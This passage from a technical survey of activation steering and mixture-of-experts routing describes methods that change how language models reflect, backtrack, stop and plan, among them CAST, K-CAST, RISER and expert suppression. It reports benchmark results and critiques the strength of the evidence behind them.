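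RISE, a method from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, uses labels only after it has found the features. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations at the ends of reasoning steps, taken from the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's answers to 500 maths problems. GPT-5 then labelled the steps as reflection, backtracking or other, which showed which features were active for each behaviour. The average of the reflection features gave a direction w of length 1. To weaken reflection, the software removes the part of the activation that lies along w:

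$$h' = h - w(w^{\top}h)$$

Adding this part instead of subtracting it strengthens reflection. On AIME 2025, the unsteered model averaged 90.5 reflection steps. Removing the part along w reduced this to 73.6, and doubling it raised the number to 131.0. Most reflection therefore remained even when the direction was completely removed at the points of intervention, so other features must also support the behaviour. These interventions were also made at the last layer, and only at the end of each step, so they directly affect only the first token of the next step, and the rest of the change follows from that token.

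In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) look for skills in a model's activations rather than starting with a named behaviour. They average the activations over each of 50,000 worked maths examples, then use principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which the examples differ most. GPT-5 then describes the examples at the two ends of each direction. In Llama3-8B, the main direction runs from symbolic calculus to conceptual reasoning about discrete objects, such as graphs. In Qwen2.5-3B, it runs from symbolic calculus to proofs about combinatorial strategies. A list of skills written by people would miss this difference because it would be the same for both models.

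Steering Llama3-8B towards symbolic calculus raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 41.4% to at most 43.1%. The share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 71.0% to 75.8%. But steering in the opposite direction also raised this share, to as much as 74.2%, so some of the gain may come from making the attempts more varied rather than from selecting a useful skill. Kang and colleagues did not measure whether the steered solutions used more symbolic calculus.

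### Confidence and the decision to stop

Reflection and backtracking may partly depend on how confident the model is. Zhang and colleagues searched their features for those that made the model's next-token predictions most certain. Steering with the resulting confidence vector reduced reflection on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 steps and backtracking from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question out of 30. This suggests that much of the removed text did not help the model answer correctly, though 30 questions are too few to rule out moderate harm. Adjusting the mix of three confidence vectors for each question improved accuracy by up to 4.66 points.

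*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence by the model's self-reports. It studies three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models at answer proposals, the points where a trace reaches an answer and could stop, such as the first "8 km/h" in the river problem. In 84–89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, about five to nine times.

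After each proposal, the researchers appended "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the model's expected rating from the probabilities of the digits. They computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones. They also computed a commitment direction by subtracting the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at final ones. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028.

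The table shows the difference between adding and subtracting each direction. The chance of backtracking is the probability that the next token is a word such as "Wait" or "But".

| Model | Chance of backtracking, commitment direction | Chance of backtracking, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 55.6 points | 58.5 points | 1.1 | 4.7 |
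| Qwen3 32B | 64.1 points | 64.5 points | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 81.4 points | 74.4 points | 0.6 | 6.1 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the direction built for that purpose, but the commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. Perpendicular directions can have the same effect because one output can depend on many directions. If the chance of backtracking depends on the sum of the first two numbers in an activation, then adding (1, 0, 0) changes it as much as adding (0, 1, 0).

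The words each direction favours suggest why the transfer works only one way. The commitment direction mostly affects words such as "However" and "But", so it may act close to the point where the model chooses its next word. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction favours "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other, which looks more like a judgement that could influence both the rating and the decision to continue. Cheng and colleagues don't claim that one direction captures all of a model's confidence. They note that some traces end with a resigned guess, so a model can stop without being confident.

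Steering the last token of a proposal sharply lowered the chance of backtracking in all three models. Replacing the proposal with a more confident sentence lowered it slightly in one model and barely changed it in the other two. However, adding a confident sentence after the proposal made the model end its trace soon afterwards more often than steering that one token did.

The researchers then steered every token after an earlier proposal. Adding the confidence direction shortened the rest of the response by an average of 1,323 tokens, and subtracting it lengthened the rest by an average of 2,511. Accuracy changed little at the best steering strengths. In normal use, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will appear, so the researchers also steered weakly from the first token. Responses became 8–20% shorter, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 0.4–2.3 points. The loss was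 larger on some hard problems. Olmo 3 fell from 80.8% to 75.8% on AIME 2026. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence makes the model skip backtracking it needs. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of Olmo 3's lost accuracy, but its responses were then only 7% shorter instead of 15%.

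## Deciding when to steer and with which vector

Cheng and colleagues waited 5,000 tokens before steering Olmo 3, whatever the question. A model would finish the river problem long before then, and on a hard competition problem it might need to be steered towards checking at several points in its reasoning.

The software can instead use the model's activations to decide whether to steer, how strongly, and with which vector. It can do this once, after the model has processed the prompt, or at every token.

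### A gate on the prompt

Steering a chat model with a refusal vector makes it turn down harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In an example from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), a steered Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters refused to name two countries that use the euro.

Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), adds a second vector that acts as a switch. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, in this case for refusal. The condition vector c represents a kind of prompt, such as a harmful request. The software measures how closely the prompt's activation h lines up with c, and adds v only if the match exceeds a threshold θ:

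$$h' = h + f(s)\,\alpha v, \qquad s = \cos\big(h, \text{proj}_c h\big), \qquad f(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of h that lies along c. Suppose activations have only two numbers, with h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0). The part of h along c is then (3, 0), and the cosine between h and (3, 0) is 3/5, or 0.6. The software would steer if the threshold were 0.5 but not if it were 0.7. Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a function that compresses large values, which makes the gate more predictable.

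Both vectors come from contrasting texts. For the refusal behaviour vector, the researchers combined 100 instructions with 100 typical response openings, such as "Sorry I can't" for refusing and "Sure! Let me" for complying. They averaged the activations over the openings, so this vector reflects how a response begins. For the harmful condition vector, they used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and the same number of harmless ones. They averaged over the whole prompt, so this vector reflects what a prompt is about. They then used principal component analysis to find the main direction along which the two groups differ in each case.

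An automatic search finds the layer and threshold that best separate the two kinds of prompt, while the researchers choose the strength and layers for the behaviour vector by hand. Once a prompt meets the condition, the software adds the behaviour vector for the rest of the response.

With the gate in place, the small Qwen model did answer the question about the euro, although the first "country" it named was the European Union. Steering did not cause this mistake, because the gate had left the model unsteered. Conditions can also be combined or reversed. One rule makes a model refuse if the prompt matches either a vector for hate speech or one for adult content, and another makes it refuse any prompt that does not concern legal advice.

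The formula is not specific to refusal. When a prompt resembles problems the model often gets wrong, the same gate could switch on a vector that promotes checking. But the gate would control only whether to steer, because the steering strength and direction are fixed in advance.

### Choosing the sign of the push

Steering with a fixed direction can help on some inputs and harm on others. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A model judging whether the conclusion follows from the premises is often influenced by whether the conclusion sounds true. For example, it may accept "All students read; some readers are professors; therefore some students are professors", an invalid argument with a plausible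 conclusion.

The researchers generated about 16,000 syllogisms by filling logical templates with nouns, so that validity and plausibility varied independently. They measured accuracy and the content effect. The content effect averages two kinds of difference in accuracy, those between plausible and implausible arguments and those between valid and invalid arguments that are equally plausible. A model that used only logical form would have a content effect near zero.

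The steering vector was the average activation before correct judgements minus the average before incorrect ones. At a fixed strength, it raised the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from 58.2% to 73.6%. For two 3-billion-parameter models, however, no fixed strength improved the balance between accuracy and content effect. A negative strength generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and a positive strength improved it on invalid ones. The vector therefore seems largely to push the model towards answering "invalid", or "valid" when subtracted, so a fixed sign raises accuracy on one half of the arguments and lowers it on the other.

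K-CAST chooses the sign separately for each argument. It stores the activations of labelled training arguments, with y = +1 for valid and y = −1 for invalid. Given a new argument x, it finds the k stored activations closest to the new one and takes a vote:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{j \in N_k(x)} y_j\Big), \qquad h' = h - \hat{y}(x)\,\alpha v$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of nearest neighbours. If three of five neighbours are valid and two are invalid, the sum is +1, so the software subtracts the vector. The researchers compared this method with a version of CAST that chooses the sign using one condition vector for valid arguments and another for invalid ones.

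| Model and measure | Unsteered | CAST | K-CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy | 77.8% | 81.0% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, content effect | 17.5 | 15.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy | 85.3% | 85.9% | 85.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, content effect | 7.1 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The gate makes Llama's large apparent improvement in logical reasoning hard to interpret. K-CAST chooses the sign by predicting whether the argument is valid, which is the question the model is supposed to answer. It then pushes the model towards the predicted answer. A program that only printed the neighbours' vote might do as well, and testing one would show whether the language model adds anything. The neighbours may also vote correctly because they share the new argument's logical template.

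The experiment suggests that Llama's activations hold better information about validity than its answers do. This is useful, but it does not show that the model reasoned more carefully.

K-CAST needs labelled examples of the property that determines the sign, so it can't be used unchanged on tasks that don't involve judging validity. Valentino and colleagues tried the fixed version of the vector on other tasks, with mixed results. On ProntoQA, a set of multi-premise deductive puzzles, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 53.6% to 56.4%, while Gemma 2 9B's fell from 62.2% to 52.2%.

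### Mixing several vectors for one prompt

CAST and K-CAST each control a single steering vector, but a question about the finances of a drug trial may require both arithmetic and medical knowledge. *RISER* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains a router that uses the prompt's activation to mix vectors from a library of six.

The researchers built the library from 500 problems in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Each problem had one prompt that encouraged rigorous reasoning and another that discouraged it. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to discard pairs whose responses did not differ as intended. For each remaining pair, they subtracted the activation for the discouraging prompt from the activation for the encouraging one. They then sorted these differences into six clusters and averaged each cluster to get a vector, which they scaled to length 1.

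The vectors are named numerical calculation, logical reasoning, ethical alignment, reading comprehension, scientific analysis and domain knowledge. They are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so adding one should barely change the activation's components along the others.

The router is a small network with about 5 million parameters. It reads the activation of the prompt's last token at a middle layer, such as layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, and has two outputs. The selection head gives each vector i a probability $p_i$ of being useful, and the strength head gives it a strength $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 2. The software keeps the vectors whose probability passes 0.7 and adds them together:

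$$v_{\text{inject}} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,\alpha_i\,v_i, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_i > 0.7 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the library had only three vectors, with probabilities (0.9, 0.4, 0.8) and strengths (1.5, 1.0, 0.5). The first and third vectors pass the threshold and the second does not, so w = (1, 0, 1) and the sum is

$$v_{\text{inject}} = 1.5\,v_1 + 0.5\,v_3$$

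The second vector's strength of 1.0 has no effect. Because the router outputs selection and strength separately, it can select a vector with high confidence and still apply it weakly, as with the third one here. The software adds the mixture at the chosen layer and keeps it in place while the model writes. The router chooses only once, so it can't switch from planning at the start to checking at the end.

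Training the router takes two stages and leaves the language model unchanged. In the first, the researchers searched for combinations of vectors and strengths that led to correct answers on 200 MMLU questions, then trained the router to reproduce the ones they found. In the second, the router tried its own combinations on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and received a reinforcement learning reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A penalty discouraged combinations that moved the model's next-token probabilities far from their unsteered values.

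The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. CAA (contrastive activation addition) uses a single vector at its best strength. ARC-C has school science questions, Ethics has moral judgements, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Step-by-step prompt | CAA | CAST | RISER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.5% | 47.1% | 49.8% | 53.3% |
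| GSM8K | 79.8% | 85.3% | 82.9% | 84.6% | 85.2% |
| GPQA | 31.0% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.1% | 44.0% | 46.2% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| ARC-C | 63.7% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 67.2% |
| Ethics | 48.6% | 49.3% | 53.2% | 52.4% | 52.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 56.4% | 58.9% | 59.6% | 59.4% | 59.8% |

Averaged over the seven benchmarks, RISER scored 3.0 points higher than step-by-step prompting, 2.9 higher than CAA and 1.7 higher than CAST. Its largest lead over prompting was on MMLU-Pro, which also supplied its training questions, though the test used different ones. On the moral judgements, a single fixed vector did better than the router. Ye and colleagues suggest that these questions all need much the same thing, so a router has little to choose between.

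RISER also produced shorter responses than step-by-step prompting, averaging 1,392 tokens instead of 4,033 on MATH and 3,056 instead of 6,195 on GPQA.

There are reasons to be cautious about some of the other figures. With step-by-step prompting, the model scored 31.2% on GPQA in the main comparison and 34.5% in a later one, a difference slightly larger than RISER's lead over CAST on that benchmark. The later comparison also includes LoRA, which trains small add-on weights. On each of the seven benchmarks, LoRA's score matches either RISER's or the prompted model's to one decimal place. That many exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so this comparison is poor evidence that the router performs about as well as training the weights.

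### What the router contributes

The researchers also tested reduced versions of the system on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | MATH | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 53.3% | 36.8% | 59.8% |
| Router without reinforcement learning | 49.4% | 31.2% | 54.6% |
| Strongest vector only | 51.6% | 33.5% | 60.2% |
| Steering at layer 5 | 48.5% | 31.5% | 55.0% |
| Steering at layer 28 | 49.0% | 32.0% | 56.1% |
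| Reinforcement learning on the model itself | 47.6% | 34.6% | 58.6% |

Most of the router's benefit depends on reinforcement learning. Without it, the router scored barely higher than the unsteered model on GPQA and lower on TruthfulQA. Mixing vectors rather than using only the strongest added 1.7 points on MATH and 3.3 on GPQA, but slightly lowered the score on TruthfulQA. Moving the intervention by one layer lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.2 points, and moving it to an early or late layer removed most of the gain.

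None of these versions replaced the six vectors with random directions while keeping the trained router. Such a test would show whether these particular directions matter or whether reinforcement learning could find a useful mixture of almost any six.

A router and library built for one model worked partly on others from the same family. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B gained 4.9 points with the router and library from the 14-billion-parameter model, 5.3 with those from the 32-billion-parameter model, and 6.5 with its own. The 7-billion-parameter model's router and library added only 2.5 and 2.1 points to the two larger models. Transfers between Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 changed scores by no more than half a point. Expanding the library was easier than transferring it to another model. After brief further training of the router on 200 examples, a seventh vector for programming helped raise the HumanEval score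 from 56.3% to 59.9%.

For MATH questions, the router gave numerical calculation an average strength of 1.42 and logical reasoning 0.63. The vector with the highest average strength was scientific analysis for GPQA (1.24) and ethical alignment for Ethics (1.37). A router that recognised only the subject of a question could make much the same choices. Ye and colleagues concede that the vectors mostly capture broad patterns tied to subject domains, and they hope to find finer skills that work across domains in future work. On the river problem, RISER would probably choose calculation, but it has no vector for checking.

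### A choice at every token

The hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model, described at the start, chooses again at each token, and its categories are kinds of reasoning step rather than subjects.

The categories come from the sparse autoencoder that Venhoff and colleagues trained on the reasoning model's traces, about 430,000 sentences answering 12,102 MMLU-Pro questions. The autoencoder had few features, and at most three could be active for any sentence, which restricted it to broad groups. OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote a title and description for each group based on typical sentences from it. The titles for one 7-billion-parameter model included "Listing Given Data", "Recalling Standard Equations" and "Conclusion Statements".

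A person who had not seen o4-mini's titles for 15 categories wrote their own. Eight matched o4-mini's exactly, six matched partly and one disagreed. The person tended to name the subject matter where o4-mini named the function, such as "Calculate physical properties" instead of "Applying Known Formulas". This is fair agreement, but it shows how easily such categories can mix subject and function.

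To build the vectors, the researchers had the base model read traces written by the reasoning model. At each position, they compared the base model's most likely next token with the token that actually followed. Wherever the two differed, they labelled the position with the reasoning model's most active category. They then trained one vector $V_c$ per category, together with a small network that sets the strength α, to make the base model predict the actual token:

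$$h' = h + \alpha(h, c)\,V_c$$

The strength depends on the category c and the base model's current activation h. The training questions came mainly from a maths collection and a set of general reasoning problems. Because results varied between training runs, the researchers trained three sets of vectors for each pair of models and kept the set that did best on separate questions.

While the hybrid runs, the system uses the same kind of disagreement to decide when to steer, adding a vector only when the two models predict different next tokens. In the river problem, the base model might be about to stop after "v = 10", while the reasoning model would continue by subtracting the current. The system would then identify the category of step, perhaps a calculation, and add that category's vector. The base model still picks the next token itself.

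In one example, these small pushes led to a correct answer where the base model alone gave a wrong one. The problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when the quadratic $ax^2 + bx + c$ stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and began trying specific values. It found that a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1 satisfy the constraints and give 17, the correct answer. The system steered about 12% of the tokens, using six categories such as calculation, problem decomposition and generating candidate answers. None of the six was specifically for checking, so the fact that the model questioned its first result seems to have been a side effect of the other pushes.

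### How much of the gap the hybrid closes

The study reports how much of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models the hybrid recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

In an earlier version of the paper, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4% on MATH500, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 86.4%, and their hybrid scored 84.4%. The hybrid recovered 21.0 of the 23.0 points between the two models, or 91%.

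The averages given earlier, 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation, come from the version published at ICML 2026. The 11% seems to include QwQ-32B, which the paper lists as trained by both methods. The four models trained only by distillation average about 8%. The 76% also averages over benchmarks with different results. The hybrids with 7 and 32 billion parameters recovered only 49–60% on two sets of competition problems, and higher recovery on the easier school problems in GSM8K raised their averages.

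The system steered about 5–12% of tokens in the pairs trained with reinforcement learning and 12–24% in the distilled pairs, where recovery was much lower. In the distilled pair with 14 billion parameters, nearly all of the steering used just two categories from the library, restating the problem and what the paper calls metacognitive markers. This fits the researchers' concession that their method may be bad at finding vectors for distilled models.

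The ICML hybrid recovered at most 28% of the gap when the researchers randomized the category, position or direction, or left only the learned strength intact. The tests in the earlier version had different results because that hybrid also had a general vector, trained to capture what the reasoning model's traces have in common, such as writing in the first person. The table shows the earlier hybrid's results on MATH500 for the QwQ-32B pair.

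| System | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector, random category vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector, categories chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

The general vector alone produced nearly two thirds of the hybrid's gain. The right categories added 7.6 points, which is substantial but less than the headline result suggests. The reasoning model also had more influence in this version, because the system tried several steering strengths at each steered position and kept the token that the reasoning model rated most likely.

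The sharp contrast between the two kinds of training did not appear in this version either. Its distilled pairs with 14 and 32 billion parameters recovered 57–82% of the gap, whereas distilled pairs in the ICML version, which relies on the category vectors and a learned strength, recovered very little. The contrast therefore depends at least partly on how researchers build the hybrid.

### Does reinforcement learning mainly teach timing?

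Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion about reinforcement learning combines a claim about ability with a claim about timing. The first, that the base model already has most of the abilities, is well supported. The base model's weights never change, and about ten vectors are too few to store solutions to hundreds of different problems. Ward and colleagues' finding that a direction from a base model can trigger backtracking in a reasoning model also fits, though that direction did not make the base model itself backtrack.

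The evidence on timing is weaker, because the hybrid uses the reasoning model throughout. The two models' predictions will sometimes differ because it is time for a new kind of step, and sometimes because the base model is about to write a wrong number. In the second case, the gate works as an error detector, and a push gives the base model another chance to get the number right. Steering at random positions removes both kinds of help, so that test can't separate their effects.

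A stricter test would use a controller that had learned general rules about timing, such as checking a result after a long calculation, but could not follow the problem. If a hybrid with this controller still recovered most of the gap, the case for timing would be much stronger.

Differences in prompting may also have widened the gap. In the ICML version, the base model and the hybrid got only a short request to answer the question, while the reasoning model was also told to reason step by step. The researchers chose the plain prompt so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the steering. But the base model might have scored higher with the longer instruction, which would have left a smaller gap for steering to close.

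All of the accuracy tests used maths, and the categories the system used most often reflect this. "Performing Calculations" accounted for 37% of the steered positions on MATH500 with the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, and announcing the answer accounted for 28% with the smallest such model. The results are therefore better evidence about calculating and laying out a solution than about backtracking or checking, and they don't show whether reinforcement learning works the same way for programming or science.

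### Finer gates

Recent methods make other parts of the intervention depend on the input. *GAPS*, by Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), steers each number in the activation only if that number reliably distinguishes wanted from unwanted text and its current value is more typical of unwanted text. This limits the overshoot that steering by a fixed amount can cause. In Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of unsteered continuations were toxic. A gate that scaled the whole vector reduced this to 3.52%, and adding GAPS reduced it to 0.48%, under the same limits on damage to the model's other abilities.

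*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) uses a predictor to choose which layers to steer, and how many, for each prompt. On yes/no questions about personality traits, the predictor achieved 93% of the gain from the best possible choice of three layers in one model and 65% in another. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses among several directions for the same concept according to where the current activation lies. On TruthfulQA, this improved a combined score for truth and informativeness by an average of 9.9% over the best fixed-direction method. Neither paper tested steering towards planning, checking or backtracking.

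## Selecting experts inside a mixture-of-experts model

Steering vectors change a token's activation. In a mixture-of-experts model, someone can instead change which subnetworks, called experts, process it. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight experts per token in each of its 48 layers, so every token passes through 384 experts in total.

### The arithmetic of routing

At each layer, the router multiplies the token's activation h by a matrix W to get one score per expert. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

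$$z = Wh, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities, the set S. It rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and uses them to weight the experts' outputs $E_i(h)$:

$$g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(h)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k = 2. Normally A and B run, with weights 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. To suppress A, the software lowers its score below all the others before the router chooses. B and C then run, with weights 0.3/0.45 = 2/3 and 0.15/0.45 = 1/3. To activate D instead, the software raises its score just above A's. D and A then run, with weights of about 1/2 each, and B does not run.

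Editing one expert therefore always affects others. Suppressing A also activates C and nearly doubles B's weight.

### Finding experts to edit

An early method, RICE, looks for experts associated with the marker that opens a reasoning trace. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, recorded which experts DeepSeek-R1 used for each token. They then measured how closely each expert e goes with a marker x:

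$$\text{nPMI}(x, e) = \frac{\log_2 \big(p(e \mid x)/p(e)\big)}{-\log_2 p(x, e)}$$

This score is 1 if the expert and the marker occur only together, and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers subtracted the scores for the closing marker and for the word "Alternatively" from the score for the opening marker. Whenever the router selected either of the two top-scoring experts, they multiplied that expert's weight by 64. In the toy layer, this would raise B's weight from 0.375 to 24, because the published formula doesn't rescale the weights afterwards.

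With RICE, DeepSeek-R1 solved three more of the 30 problems on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2024 result is weak evidence, because the researchers used that exam both to find the experts and to choose the multiplier. The score also changed erratically with the multiplier, dropping from 83.3% at 4 to 73.3% at 8. AIME 2025 is a cleaner test, but a written prompt placed before the trace raised accuracy there by as much as RICE did. Applying a multiplier of 64 to two random experts lowered the AIME 2024 score from 73.3% to 66.7%.

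SteerMoE finds experts by contrasting inputs, and it can suppress them as well as activate them. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, used it to make models rely on a supplied document. They presented the same question with and without a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. Looking only at the tokens of the question, they computed for each expert

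$$\Delta_i = p_i^{\text{with}} - p_i^{\text{without}}$$

where each p is the share of tokens for which expert i ran. An expert that ran for 30% of the tokens with the passage and 10% without it has a Δ of 0.2. The software activates the experts with the most positive values and suppresses those with the most negative ones, using the edits described above.

When a document stated that Google developed the iPod, Qwen3 answered "Apple" before steering and "Google" afterwards. Scores for following the document rose by up to 27% across several models, and scores on ordinary reading questions changed little. The edit selects whether the model relies on the document or on what it learned in training, and the selected source can be wrong.

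### What router scores reveal about a reasoning step

In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues applied SteerMoE's edit to reasoning behaviours. They first tested whether the router's scores show which of the six behaviours a model is using. They labelled 330 maths traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B and trained linear probes to predict each token's label. The table gives macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over the six labels, with 1 being a perfect score.

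| Input to the probe | Numbers per token | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Router scores, layer 12 | 128 | 0.608 |
| Router scores, layers 8–16 | 1,152 | 0.659 |
| Activation, layer 14 | 2,048 | 0.658 |
| Activations, layers 8–16, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 |
| None (always predicts the most common label) | 0 | 0.096 |

The router computes its scores from the activation, so it can't add information. The result shows that reducing the activation's 2,048 numbers to 128 scores keeps most of the information that identifies the behaviour, and that combining the scores from nine layers recovers the rest.

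A probe could do well just by detecting phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me". To check this, Wang and colleagues compared several probes on whole sentences and clauses, each with the same neighbouring text as context. The probe using router scores reached 0.709, compared with 0.624 for the model's input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token before the first layer), 0.566 for word counts and 0.124 for position in the trace. Removing the first five tokens of each longer segment lowered the router probe's score only from 0.693 to 0.677, while using those five tokens alone gave 0.626.

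Opening phrases therefore don't explain the result. But GPT-5.5 assigned the labels by reading the text, and word counts capture only some of the information it could have used. A small language model trained on the same segments would be a stronger baseline.

The researchers then looked for experts that ran more often during a behaviour than in the dataset as a whole. They used six datasets covering maths, programming, science, general knowledge and common sense. For planning, reflection and conclusion, six of the top ten experts at layer 12 were the same in all six datasets.

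To test whether experts predict a behaviour across domains, they took the behaviour's top ten experts from one dataset and ranked the segments of another dataset by how often those experts ran. At layer 36, a segment with the behaviour ranked above one without it 76.8% of the time on average (chance is 50%). The figure was 81.1% for conclusion and 74.5% for restatement, both between the values given earlier for reflection and execution. Execution may transfer worst because deriving an equation has little in common with tracing a program. Without the first five tokens of each segment, the cross-domain average was still 72.2%.

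### Suppressing planning experts

Wang and colleagues steered four models on four benchmarks. For each benchmark, they chose a set of experts by comparing candidate sets on separate development problems, then kept it fixed for the test. Every chosen set suppressed experts associated with planning. Each cell below gives the change in tokens, then the change in accuracy in percentage points. AICrypto consists of multiple-choice questions about cryptography.

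| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | AICrypto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, 26 billion | −32.2%, 0.0 | −24.9%, +2.2 | −21.2%, −0.5 | −44.9%, +2.2 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | −23.1%, +0.6 | −22.0%, +2.1 | −19.8%, −0.3 | −30.0%, +1.0 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | −62.4%, +0.4 | −18.6%, 0.0 | −23.9%, +1.5 | −63.3%, +0.5 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | −33.3%, +1.1 | −30.9%, +3.3 | −37.6%, +0.5 | −56.0%, +0.5 |

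Token use fell by a median of 30.4%. Accuracy fell in only two of the 16 cases, by at most half a point. The gains on AIME are smaller than they look, because with eight attempts at each of 30 problems, 3.3 points is only eight answers out of 240.

Suppressing equally large sets of random experts made responses longer in 14 of the 16 cases and often lowered accuracy, so the savings don't come from just any disturbance to the router. The comparison is still uneven, because the behaviour-based sets were chosen for their results on the development problems and the random sets were not. Choosing the best of many random sets on the same problems would show how much of the saving comes from the behaviour labels and how much from the search.

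The researchers also tried a system instruction to keep the reasoning concise and skip unnecessary checks, which cut tokens by a median of about 15%. Steering saved more tokens in all 16 cases and was at least as accurate in 14. On AIME, the instruction lowered Gemma-4's accuracy by 7.3 points. This comparison also favored steering, because the instruction had a single fixed wording and told the model that accuracy comes first.

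The method needs development problems, which limits how freely someone could use it. Wang and colleagues found the AIME experts by searching on only 15 problems from other competitions, and the GPQA experts by searching on MMLU-Pro. For AICrypto, they reused the development set for MATH500, so a search on maths problems produced cuts of 30–63% on cryptography. This is encouraging, but much of cryptography is mathematics, and a user with a very different task might have to search again.

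### Why suppressing planning reduces checking

Suppressing reflection experts, which seems the natural way to stop a model from checking its answers too much, lengthened Qwen3-30B-A3B's responses by 5% on 100 MATH500 problems. Suppressing restatement experts lengthened them by 1%, and suppressing execution experts by 52%. Only suppressing planning experts shortened them, by 22%.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way a round of checking begins. After reaching an answer, the model writes a plan, such as "Let me check again", and then recomputes the result. In one combinatorics problem, the unmodified model reached the correct answer and checked it in four rounds. Suppressing reflection reduced its expressions of doubt from seven to three, but it still completed four rounds, whereas suppressing planning reduced the rounds to two.

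The researchers tested this explanation by steering only part of each response. Qwen3.6 typically reached its first answer 8% of the way through the trace. Suppressing planning up to that point changed little, with the first answer coming after 422 tokens instead of 441. Suppressing planning only after the first answer saved as many tokens as steering the whole trace and raised accuracy on these 100 problems from 84% to 97%. The model gained only 0.4 points on MATH500 in the main test, so the larger gain here may come from responses that would otherwise have reached this experiment's limit of 16,384 tokens.

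In another test, they rewound Qwen3.6's traces to 314 points after the first answer and regenerated about 170 tokens from each, with and without suppression. They used keywords to sort the first plan in each continuation into two categories and left out plans that matched neither.

| Planning experts | Plans to finish | Plans to try something new | Trace ends within about 170 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
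| Unmodified | 23 | 23 | 5% |
| Suppressed throughout | 68 | 11 | 17% |
| Suppressed briefly, then released | 43 | 21 | 6% |

The model therefore still produced plans, but more of them were plans to finish. In the river problem, this would mean stating the answer after the first "8 km/h" instead of going on to derive it three more ways. The steering has to be continuous, because brief suppression hardly changed how often the trace ended. In one example, the model began the postponed check soon after the suppression stopped.

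The "planning experts" run more often during planning, and suppressing them changes what the model plans to do. Wang and colleagues accept that such associations don't establish what an expert causes. Some of the change could also come from the replacement experts, like C in the toy layer. The name "planning experts" is therefore misleading if it suggests that these experts produce plans and that the model can't plan without them.

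### What an expert causes

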